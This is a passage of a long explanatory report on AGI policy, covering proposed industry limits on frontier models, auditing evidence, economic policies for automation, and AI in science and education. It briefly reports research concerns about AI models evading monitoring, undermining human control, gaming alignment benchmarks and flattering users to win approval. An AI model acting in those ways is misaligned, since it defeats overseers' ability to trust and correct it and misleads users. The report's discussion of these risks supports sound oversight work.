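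A lab that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals, so each may prefer to wait for the others. The two fishing fleets face a similar problem, since both do better if both hold back. But when competitors agree to hold back, competition authorities may see the agreement as a cartel. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. This is probably the best argument for giving the job to a body like the one Hassabis proposes, since companies could then slow down under federal supervision instead of making a private deal.

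### What would a limit measure?

Any agreement to slow down needs a way to check whether companies comply. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, for this purpose.

To calculate it, take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text of N tokens:

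loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, its perplexity is 4. On average, its uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options. Better models have lower loss and lower perplexity.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Better alignment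 would not fully resolve this worry, which differs from Amodei's, mainly about misaligned systems and the speed of progress.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his company's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, sets them out:

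- Loss comes from the first stage of training, so it doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning later.
- Developers can shift the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test.
- A cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. A higher index means a more capable model.

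| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement between companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers.

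This is a strong case against limiting loss alone, but by Kaplan's own account, Pachocki wanted limits based on loss and other measurements. Loss also has an advantage over computing power, the measure in the EU's law. An evaluator at METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Loss would reflect at least some of those gains, which a limit on computing power would miss.

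Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer than loss to what people fear, but harder to measure.

### Would the largest companies capture the process?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning. One can raise a similar objection to Hassabis, who ran a frontier lab when he proposed a body that such labs would largely fund.

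Testing could also unintentionally protect established companies. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) warns that licensing can become a "competitive moat". Smaller labs told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that the government has approved.

Hassabis's answers are an independent majority on the board, federal oversight and an exemption for models below the frontier. The exemption protects small companies only until they reach the frontier, but by then they can presumably afford a test. The funding should worry the public more than it worries developers of copycat models, because during the voluntary stage a lab that disliked its results could withhold both its models and its money. A compulsory fee set by law would largely remove that threat.

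Amodei had earlier proposed a government agency like the American aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would depend less on the industry's goodwill, but governments can abuse that power. Commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration acted against Fable partly because of a political feud with Anthropic. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the testing "where it can be seen and questioned". Published rules and a right of appeal may matter more than whether the testers work for the state.

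### Models from other countries

Hassabis would apply his rules to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. The United States can enforce them against a company that sells there, much as it enforces safety rules on imported cars. It can do far less about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hassabis warned in July that dangerous capabilities could be in open-source models within 18 months, beyond any government's control.

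Nolan reports that the August framework appears to leave out open-weight models entirely, although Chinese open-weight models are among those that worry US officials most. A US test could still show defenders what such a model can do, but no one could recall the copies already downloaded.

Hassabis presents the American body as a starting point for international standards. Amodei's third step also needs China's cooperation, and he welcomes the White House's agreement with Beijing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't let either country check whether the other has slowed down.

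### Is there enough evidence to audit?

A compulsory test is useful only if the science behind it is sound. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the debate about auditors has started with the wrong question. An auditor checks precise claims against agreed standards, as an accountant checks a company's books. For loss of control, she argues, companies don't yet make claims precise enough to verify, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

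Secret tests would help with that last problem but not with the others. If researchers don't know what behaviour reveals a dangerous model, keeping the tests secret won't help them choose the right questions.

Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could judge whether the investigators did good work.

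Her own organisation, METR, soon ran into an obstacle when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping its competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers would especially want to see it for themselves.

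Companies have started to publish more. OpenAI released its loss figures despite the commercial cost, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Evaluators now have specific figures to check, but the companies produced those figures themselves and chose what to measure.

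Hassabis can reply that his plan allows for immature tests, since passing becomes compulsory only after the procedure has proved itself. That is sensible, but different tests will mature at different times. Testers can already check whether a model can complete a hacking task, so compulsory cyber tests could come fairly soon. If the body waited until it could also reliably measure loss of control, it might wait too long to require anything. It could instead make tests compulsory one field at a time, and meanwhile require labs to give outside investigators access and let them publish their findings.

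## What economic policies do the institute's authors consider for AGI?

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) considers eleven policies for economic disruption such as job losses, which a model can cause even if it passes every safety test. Both authors work at Google DeepMind, Jacobs as an economist and research scientist and Imas as director of AGI economics. They believe that society has the tools to shape its economic future.

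They evaluate policies on four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. Roughly, a good policy would give people some say over the economy, protect their incomes, work whether automation is slow or fast, and be something a government could pass and run. These aims can conflict. A monthly payment from the state, for example, protects a person's income but may leave them dependent on whoever sets the amount.

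A Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies. Its scenarios range from mild shocks, in which people mostly need time to change jobs, to a theoretical economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends phasing in policies centred on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. The paper calls this a "least regret" strategy, presumably because it should work tolerably well in any of the scenarios. The researchers reached this recommendation using an automated method with multiple agents, so it is a structured judgement rather than a test of the policies in practice.

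### Why income could shift from labour to capital

The labour share is the part of a country's income that goes to people for their work:

labour share = total wages ÷ total income.

The rest goes to capital, meaning the owners of things like buildings, machines, software and companies. Suppose a small economy has 100 workers who earn $60,000 each. AI then raises total income by half, from $10 million to $15 million. The table shows three ways this could turn out.

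| | Total wages | Capital income | Labour share | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $6m | $4m | 60% | $60,000 |
| AI makes workers more valuable | $9m | $6m | 60% | $90,000 |
| All the gains go to owners | $6m | $9m | 40% | $60,000 |
| AI replaces much of the work | $4.5m | $10.5m | 30% | $45,000 |

In the third row, the labour share falls by a third, but the average worker is no poorer. In the last row, workers lose a quarter of their pay while the economy grows by half. There is easily enough money to compensate them, but it belongs to other people.

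Earlier machines took over some tasks, and people moved into others. AGI could be different because, by the launch essay's definition, it could do the new cognitive tasks too. Once AI can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $5, an employer has little reason to pay a bookkeeper more than $5 an hour. Wages would hold up better in physical jobs that robots can't yet do and in work where customers want a human.

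### Four kinds of policy

The policies in the table come from the Google DeepMind paper, the rival laboratory Anthropic and other economists. They may only partly overlap with Jacobs and Imas's eleven policies.

| Aim | Examples | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Insure workers | Wage insurance, longer unemployment benefits | When there are few jobs to return to |
| Retrain them | Training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations | When AI learns the new job too |
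| Tax and redistribute | Negative income tax, basic income, automation tax | When the tax base moves abroad, or wages supply most of it and then shrink |
| Spread ownership | Public investment funds, shares for workers | When the fund starts too late or owns the wrong companies |

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* matches policies to the severity of the disruption. At about 5% unemployment, it recommends training grants, wage insurance and incentives for employers to keep their staff. At 10%, it prioritizes expanding unemployment insurance, with extra support for the worst-hit sectors. If unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, the government would have to replace incomes for much of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income or a public fund. Anthropic is least certain about this stage.

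### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Suppose an accountant loses a $70,000 job and finds another that pays $50,000. A scheme that covers half the difference for two years would pay $10,000 a year. Unlike unemployment benefit, it rewards people for going back to work.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) studies an American scheme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Only workers aged 50 or over qualified, so the researchers could compare people on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The researchers estimate that the scheme paid for itself, but this depended on other jobs being available.

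Retraining has a mixed record, with better results from programmes that prepare people for particular industries. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage workers and found that they raised earnings by more than 10%. The programmes screened applicants and chose industries with good jobs to fill. Both get harder if a whole occupation needs retraining at once, or if nobody can predict which jobs AI will be doing by the end of a two-year course.

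### A negative income tax, or a basic income?

A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low and withdraws the payment gradually as they earn more. If G is the payment to someone with no earnings and t is the rate of withdrawal, then

payment = G − t × earnings, until it reaches zero.

With G = $12,000 and t = 50%, someone who earns nothing receives $12,000. Someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000 and ends up with $17,000. Someone who earns $24,000 or more receives nothing.

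A universal basic income would pay the $12,000 to everyone. For roughly 265 million American adults, this would cost about $3.2 trillion a year before taxes recovered any of it. That figure overstates the difference between the two policies, because a basic income of $12,000 combined with a 50% tax on the first $24,000 of earnings would leave everyone with the same income as the negative income tax. The practical difference is that the state can pay a basic income without knowing what anyone earns. Under a negative income tax, someone who loses a job needs the tax office to find out quickly.

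Economists have long worried that such payments discourage work. The US government sponsored four negative income tax experiments between 1968 and 1982. Robins (1985) compared their results and found that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year and wives by about three. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a more recent trial, in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month.

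These drawbacks are modest and would matter less in an economy where AI did most of the work. The trials don't show what would happen if everyone received the money, because none of them required tax rises on the scale a national programme would need.

The negative income tax suits gradual or uneven automation because spending on it rises automatically as people's earnings fall. Under near-full automation, almost everyone would receive the full payment, so it would become a basic income and cost about as much. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes basic income as expensive and possibly bad for productivity, but says some form of it may become necessary in that case.

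The same paper warns that a fixed payment would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. A payment of $12,000 is 20% of an average income of $60,000, but after ten years of 10% annual growth in incomes, it would be less than 8%. The payment could instead rise with total output or with the stock of capital.

### Taxing automation

An automation tax would charge companies for replacing people. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models why even a government that cares only about profits would have a reason to impose one. In its model, a company that lays off a worker keeps the whole saving, but other companies lose most of that worker's spending.

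Suppose ten companies can each save $20,000 by replacing one worker with AI. Each replaced worker would then spend $30,000 less, or $3,000 less at each company. For simplicity, assume that each dollar of lost sales reduces profit by a dollar.

1. A company that automates alone gains $20,000 − $3,000 = $17,000.
2. All ten therefore automate. Each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000 in sales, so each ends up $10,000 worse off.
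3. A tax of $27,000 per replaced worker, equal to the harm to the other nine companies, turns the $17,000 gain into a $10,000 loss. No company automates.

A tax on all capital income wouldn't change the decision. At a rate of 25%, the company would still gain $12,750 by automating. A basic income wouldn't change it either, because people would receive the payment whether or not they had a job, and each layoff would still remove the same wage. In the model, retraining workers and giving them shares partly help, because both return some spending power to people who lose their jobs.

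The argument for this tax depends on the lost wages not being replaced by other spending, but owners may spend the money they save or invest it in new data centres. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas and the economist Phil Trammell discussed why a collapse in demand is unlikely. If they are right, the case for the tax is much weaker, although governments might still want the revenue. The tax is also hard to apply, because a company can automate by not hiring, without laying anyone off.

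### A payment or a share?

Governments could give people part of the income from capital by taxing that income, or by owning some of the capital through a public fund. In the last row of the first table, capital earns $10.5 million. A 20% tax would raise $2.1 million, or $21,000 for each of the 100 workers. A fund that owned 20% of the capital and paid out all its income would give them the same amount. After that, the two policies would have different effects.

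| | Tax-funded transfer | Share in a public fund |
|---|---|---|
| When it can start | Once the tax takes effect | Once the fund has acquired the shares |
| If AI profits double | Doubles only if the law ties it to profits | Doubles, if companies pay the profits out |
| If profits collapse | The state can borrow to keep paying | The payment and the fund's value both fall |
| Profits of foreign companies | Mostly out of reach | Within reach, because the fund can buy foreign shares |
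| Say over companies | None | Votes at shareholder meetings |

The fund's main drawback is the purchase price. If capital sells for ten times its yearly income, a fifth of it costs $8 million before automation and $21 million after, which is more than everyone in the economy combined earns in a year. This is a good reason to start early, although share prices rise as soon as investors expect the profits. A government could also require AI companies to hand over some shares, which would work much like a tax.

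Alaska has run a small version since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the dividend had no effect on total employment and increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend is usually one or two thousand dollars a year, far too little to live on. Politicians can also cut it, as Alaska's governor did by about half in 2016 to help with a budget deficit.

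Constantin lists "giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth" among the questions the institute raises. To spread ownership, Anthropic would start by making existing government-backed investment accounts, which can hold only index funds, available to more people and letting the accounts hold other investments.

### How much would compensation cost?

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models two groups of workers, one that AI makes more productive and one that it replaces. It looks for the smallest tax on the more productive workers that would leave the replaced workers no worse off than before.

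| Stage | Electrician's wage | Translator's wage | Tax on the electrician to restore the translator's $50,000 | Tax to make their incomes equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $60,000 | $45,000 | 8% | 13% |
| Middle | $100,000 | $30,000 | 20% | 35% |
| Late | $300,000 | $20,000 | 10% | 47% |

These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern in the model. The tax needed to prevent losses first rises and then falls, because the winners' incomes grow so much that a small part of them is enough. Voters who want only to prevent losses may therefore face the highest tax in the middle of the transition. If voters want to share the gains equally by keeping the two incomes in a fixed ratio, the tax needed keeps rising as AI improves.

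### What the jobs figures show

These policies are urgent only if AI is displacing workers. Three 2026 studies suggest it may be affecting young people's chances of being hired, but they don't show mass unemployment.

| Study | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *No Widespread Displacement* (August) | Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs, against their peers | Employment 19% lower |
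| Banque de France, *Generative AI* (October) | Hiring in French occupations with more and less exposure to AI, since late 2022 | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US (November) | US white-collar employment, against its pre-pandemic trend | 1.5 million fewer jobs than the trend predicts |

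The Burning Glass figure is the largest but also the hardest to attribute to AI. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The Burning Glass figure compares employment with an old trend, so it reflects everything that has changed since, including interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. The researchers call AI only a possible cause. The other two studies isolate AI better because they compare jobs by their exposure to it, but exposed jobs could still have done worse for other reasons.

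The Burning Glass researchers attribute the gap to people who were never hired, not to layoffs. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job has no previous wage to insure and no employer to reward for keeping her, but a negative income tax or a dividend from a public fund would reach her. The evidence is too limited to settle the question, but it supports the Google DeepMind paper's choice of a negative income tax more than it supports wage insurance.

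Imas, summarising the essay he wrote with Koh and Legg, expects AI to affect wages before employment or the structure of markets. The skills of individual agents have grown exponentially while the economy has seemed "almost remarkably unchanged", partly because companies compete as organisations, which a single capable agent can't replace. If agents learn to coordinate well enough, companies could grow far beyond today's limits on their size. Employment figures could therefore look reassuring until quite late, and governments would get an earlier warning from wages and the labour share, which Anthropic also recommends tracking.

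### Too much, or too little?

Economists who think the danger is overstated can point to the steady French headcount. They can also argue that companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, which gives workers time to move. On this view, a large new entitlement would be an expensive answer to a problem that may never arrive, and an automation tax would slow the growth that makes everyone richer. This is a serious objection to a basic income now, but a much weaker one to a negative income tax, which costs little extra if wages hold up.

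Others think the usual policies are far too small. RAND ran 26 scenario games between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In *Infinite Potential*, Sytsma (2026) reports that players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. These warnings reflect what informed people fear, and RAND had built economic crises into the scenarios, so the games don't measure how likely these outcomes are.

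Amodei has suggested that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* that, if demand for labour fell permanently, Amodei would consider funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. Anthropic also concedes that AI may advance so fast that some of its proposals become inadequate before anyone can implement them.

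Both sides have reason to want policies that expand automatically, because governments are slow to pass new ones. Public opinion is another constraint. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey that tested 79 economic policies and gave people arguments for and against them. CSAIP, which designs policies as well as polling on them, concludes that some of the policies large enough to address the problem would struggle to win public support. Jacobs and Imas's fourth criterion, feasibility, may therefore rule out policies that do well on the other three.

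### Countries without frontier developers

Most of these policies assume that a government can tax those who gain from AGI. Suppose a company in Manila replaces a call-centre worker who earned $6,000 a year with an American AI service that costs $2,000. The Philippines loses the wage and the tax on it, while much of the $2,000 becomes income in the United States. If a company in Ohio did the same, the American government could tax the AI company and compensate the worker.

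The institute's essay *The case for global benefit from AI* makes the case for spreading the gains beyond the countries that build the technology. Sirimanne and Fu (2025) argue that this won't happen by itself, and that governments and civil society must change the incentives behind AI's development. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* sets out three ways to do it:

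- **Sharing resources**, such as computing power and data, would let a country build systems for its own needs. It could also raise security concerns, because some of the same resources have military uses.
- **Expanding access** to finished models is probably the quickest, and would help a clinic or a school directly. But the supplier or its government can withdraw it, as foreign users of Claude Fable 5 discovered.
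- **Transferring money** would let poorer countries pay for their own safety nets. It depends on rich countries or companies continuing to pay.

One proposal of the third kind is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) stress that the rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who benefits from AI. Either country may share its technology mainly to win allies, so the poorest countries won't necessarily receive it first.

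Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, thinks middle powers should not rely on anyone's generosity. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he proposes that a group of them build their own frontier models, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years. A coalition of rich countries might be able to afford that, but the Philippines could not. A smaller country could get some of the profits more cheaply through a public fund that bought shares in foreign AI companies, though the fund would give it no control over the technology and no guarantee of access.

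## What could AGI change in science, education and philosophy?

A country that shared AGI's profits fairly would still have to decide what to use the technology for. On its home page, the DeepMind Institute describes the launch essay as a call for "interdisciplinary thinking" about what AGI means for humanity. On science and education, the best evidence so far comes from experiments published elsewhere.

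### Discoveries and how researchers checked them

Google DeepMind's best-known scientific result is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Hassabis and Manyika (2026) describe this as a fifty-year-old problem, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for solving it. Hassabis and Manyika (2024) wrote in Fortune that more than two million researchers in 190 countries had used AlphaFold within three years. AlphaFold does only this one task, while newer systems propose ideas in many fields. How far anyone should trust those ideas depends on how hard they are to check.

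In AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, Gemini models suggest changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the system keeps the best ones and changes them again. One of its tasks was to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The textbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of smaller matrices then gives 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Anyone can easily check it by multiplying out the formulas. The approach is limited to problems where a program can score the answer.

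In biology, a model's predictions have to be tested in a laboratory. In October 2025, Google and Yale University reported on C2S-Scale, a language model trained on data about individual cells. They wanted a drug that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and picked out silmitasertib, which researchers had not previously linked to this effect. In tests on human cells, the drug had no effect alone. Combined with a low dose of the immune signal interferon, it increased the display of the molecules that immune cells use to recognise tumour cells by about 50%. This confirmed the prediction in a dish, but most drugs that work at that stage never become treatments.

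A third way to check an AI system is to ask it a question whose answer is known but unpublished. Google did this in early 2025 with its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread between species of bacteria, and found that they use tails from different viruses. After two days, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first. New Scientist then reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the team, which already described this DNA taking tails from viruses. The system still had to infer that the tails came from different viruses, but this was a smaller step than it first appeared.

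### What becomes scarce when ideas are cheap?

Where testing needs a laboratory, the number of discoveries depends on how many tests scientists can run and how often they test a correct idea:

discoveries = tests × share of tested ideas that are correct.

Suppose a laboratory can run 20 tests a month and one idea in a hundred is correct. It makes a discovery about every five months. A model could raise that to two discoveries a month by picking ideas well enough for one in ten to be correct, but supplying a million more ideas of the same quality wouldn't help, because the laboratory would still run only 20 tests. Even perfect selection couldn't produce more than 20 discoveries a month, so any further gain would need more experiments. Robots can speed up some of these, but not a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

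Mathematics has no such limit, because a computer can often check a proof. The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was hard to find but very quick to verify. Someone still has to make sure the computer is checking the right statement, which the grader in Google DeepMind's simulated conference failed to do.

Understanding a result takes longer than verifying it. Tao called his article on the counterexample a "digestion", and such work is needed because a counterexample can prove a conjecture false without showing why. William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' purpose is to help people understand mathematics, and that theorems are only part of this. If he was right, mathematicians will have more to explain as proofs become easier to produce.

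Even when AI systems can use results without people, people have a practical reason to understand those results, because they can't sensibly direct research they don't follow. The choice of direction matters. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that deeper understanding leads to technologies with more power both to improve the world and to damage it. Faster science therefore increases the need for good judgement about what to build.

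AI has had individual successes in science, but it is less clear whether it is making science as a whole better. A 2026 study by Hao, Xu, Li and James Evans, the sociologist who expects AGI to come from societies of agents, compared scientists who use AI with those who don't, across about 41 million papers. The scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. A likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so researchers crowd into those areas. The comparison can't prove that AI made anyone more productive, since ambitious scientists may adopt new tools first. Most of the papers also predate today's agents, which may be better at questions with little data.

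### When AI tutoring helps

The evidence on AI is better for education than for science in one respect, because researchers can randomly assign students to an AI tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the British education company Eedi with 165 students at five UK secondary schools. The companies added LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, to text chats on Eedi's mathematics platform. Expert tutors read each message LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it before the student saw it.

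Students who had this supervised help solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students who had chatted with a human tutor alone. The tutors approved 76% of the drafts without substantive edits, according to the registration of a follow-up trial, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*.

An approval rate of 76% could save a good deal of money. If a tutor takes 40 seconds to write a message and 5 seconds to read a draft, writing 100 messages takes 4,000 seconds, while reading 100 drafts and rewriting 24 of them takes 500 + 960 = 1,460 seconds. The tutor could then help almost three times as many students in the same time. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* discusses this trial and another with a positive result, and weighs such savings against the personal connection that human tutors provide.

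The trial was small, and it measured success on the next few problems, not what students remembered a term later. It also can't show how LearnLM would do without a tutor checking its messages. The follow-up described in Eedi's *Launched* addresses the first two limits, with 1,525 students at ten schools over 12 weeks and a standardised test at the end. A larger trial of Eedi's platform, with about 5,900 students, is planned for the 2026–27 school year. According to J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap*, that trial will look particularly at students from low-income families.

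Google has also tested a tutor in Sierra Leone, a country with far fewer resources. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of Gemini's Guided Learning mode with 1,763 students at 12 schools. According to Google Cloud, at least 12 hours of use produced a gain in mathematics equivalent to moving a student from the 50th to the 64th percentile, or 1.8 to 2.5 years of extra progress.

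The percentile figure is more informative than the years. It corresponds to about 0.36 standard deviations, so the conversion to years assumes that students normally gain only 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. Where schools teach little, even a moderate improvement converts to years of learning. The 12-hour condition also matters, because students who put in more hours may have been more motivated to begin with. Unless the analysis corrected for this, some of the gain may have happened anyway.

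### When it harms

AI help can also reduce learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of practising mathematics among nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a version instructed to give hints prepared by teachers without giving away the answer. The third had only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

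| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer. They did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less, so a teacher would not have spotted the problem from the students' practice scores or impressions.

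A newer, better model than GPT-4 wouldn't necessarily fix this, since it would give students more correct answers to copy. The design of the tutor matters more. LearnLM's developers trained it to teach, and a human watched every conversation, but a student using a general chatbot at home has neither protection.

Flattery is a related danger. *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’* (Baird, 2026), published in The Guardian, profiles Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind. According to a Chinese article about his work on the site Huxiu, Gabriel thinks a model trained to win people's approval will end up flattering them, because flattery is the most efficient way to get approval. A tutor with this fault would praise a wrong answer, and students would probably like the praise.

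### What would still be worth learning?

These trials measure how well AI teaches the present curriculum, but AGI could also change what the curriculum should include. According to the Huxiu article, Hassabis now expects AGI in perhaps three to five years. A child who started secondary school in England in September 2026 will take her main exams at 16 in the summer of 2031, around the end of that period.

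When calculators took over long division, schools could spend more time on harder mathematics that calculators couldn't do. AGI, as the launch essay defines it, would leave no harder cognitive skill to move on to. If the only reason to study a subject were to do it better than a machine, there would be no reason to teach most of the curriculum.

But people also need knowledge to judge what machines tell them. Amplified oversight, for example, works only if the doctor who reads two disputed pages of a drug-trial report knows enough medicine to understand them. The Turkish result is worrying because a generation that practised with answer-giving chatbots might produce excellent work while losing the ability to tell when the chatbot is wrong.

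People also learn for reasons other than usefulness. They still play chess, decades after computers became better at it, because they enjoy being good at something difficult. NYU's *AGI's ETA* reports that Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at the university, fears that a society could outsource so much of its thinking that it leaves "very little room for human excellence". He considers this a greater risk than machines taking over. Even if he is wrong about that, schools would have to teach some skills because they are worth having, and persuade teenagers to learn them without promising that they lead to jobs.

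### Why Cave wants visions of utopia

People need some idea of a good life to decide what is worth learning and which transformations they want from AGI. Cave therefore calls for visions of utopia and looks at how AGI could help establish the conditions for human flourishing.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) shows what can happen without such a vision. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that he expected a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. If survival is the only standard, he is right, and almost any future with living people counts as a success.

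The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar case in numbers. He treats work on a better future as a complement to avoiding catastrophes such as extinction, and MacAskill, in *Better Futures*, uses a simple model:

expected value = S × F,

where S is the chance that humanity survives and F is how good the future is if it does, as a share of the best possible future. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much.

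The result depends almost entirely on F. Someone who thinks any free and prosperous society achieves 90% of what is possible would get 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for survival and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for flourishing, and would put survival first. Estimating F requires a view of the best possible future. People also agree much more readily on what counts as a disaster than on what counts as a good life, so there is a reasonable case for concentrating on disasters even if the potential gains are smaller.

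Visions of the future have practical effects, whether or not anyone can measure their value. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), in which America evolves peacefully into an egalitarian society, inspired clubs across the country that campaigned for reform, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Why utopias still matter*. In Russia, Nikolay Chernyshevsky's *What Is to Be Done?* (1863) inspired democrats, anarchists and socialists. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines how imagined futures influence governance priorities, using manifestos by people who fear an AGI apocalypse and by others who want to accelerate AI. If some vision will influence policy anyway, it is better to have several carefully considered ones.

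Cave's pragmatic utopianism is hopeful, unlike the view of people who want only to prevent the worst. It is also humble, which presumably separates him from the twentieth-century revolutionaries who were certain enough of their goal to kill for it. His essay moves from these principles to a "utopian agenda" that aims to create conditions for flourishing, which is more modest than planning how everyone should live.

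### The case against utopias

Karl Popper would have doubted that modesty could last. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that anyone who tries to rebuild a whole society needs a fixed ideal. Science can't prove that one ideal is better than another, so planners who can't persuade their opponents end up suppressing them. They also change so many things at once that they can't tell which change caused which result, so they can't learn from their mistakes. Popper preferred to attack definite evils, such as poverty and disease, through reforms small enough to test and reverse.

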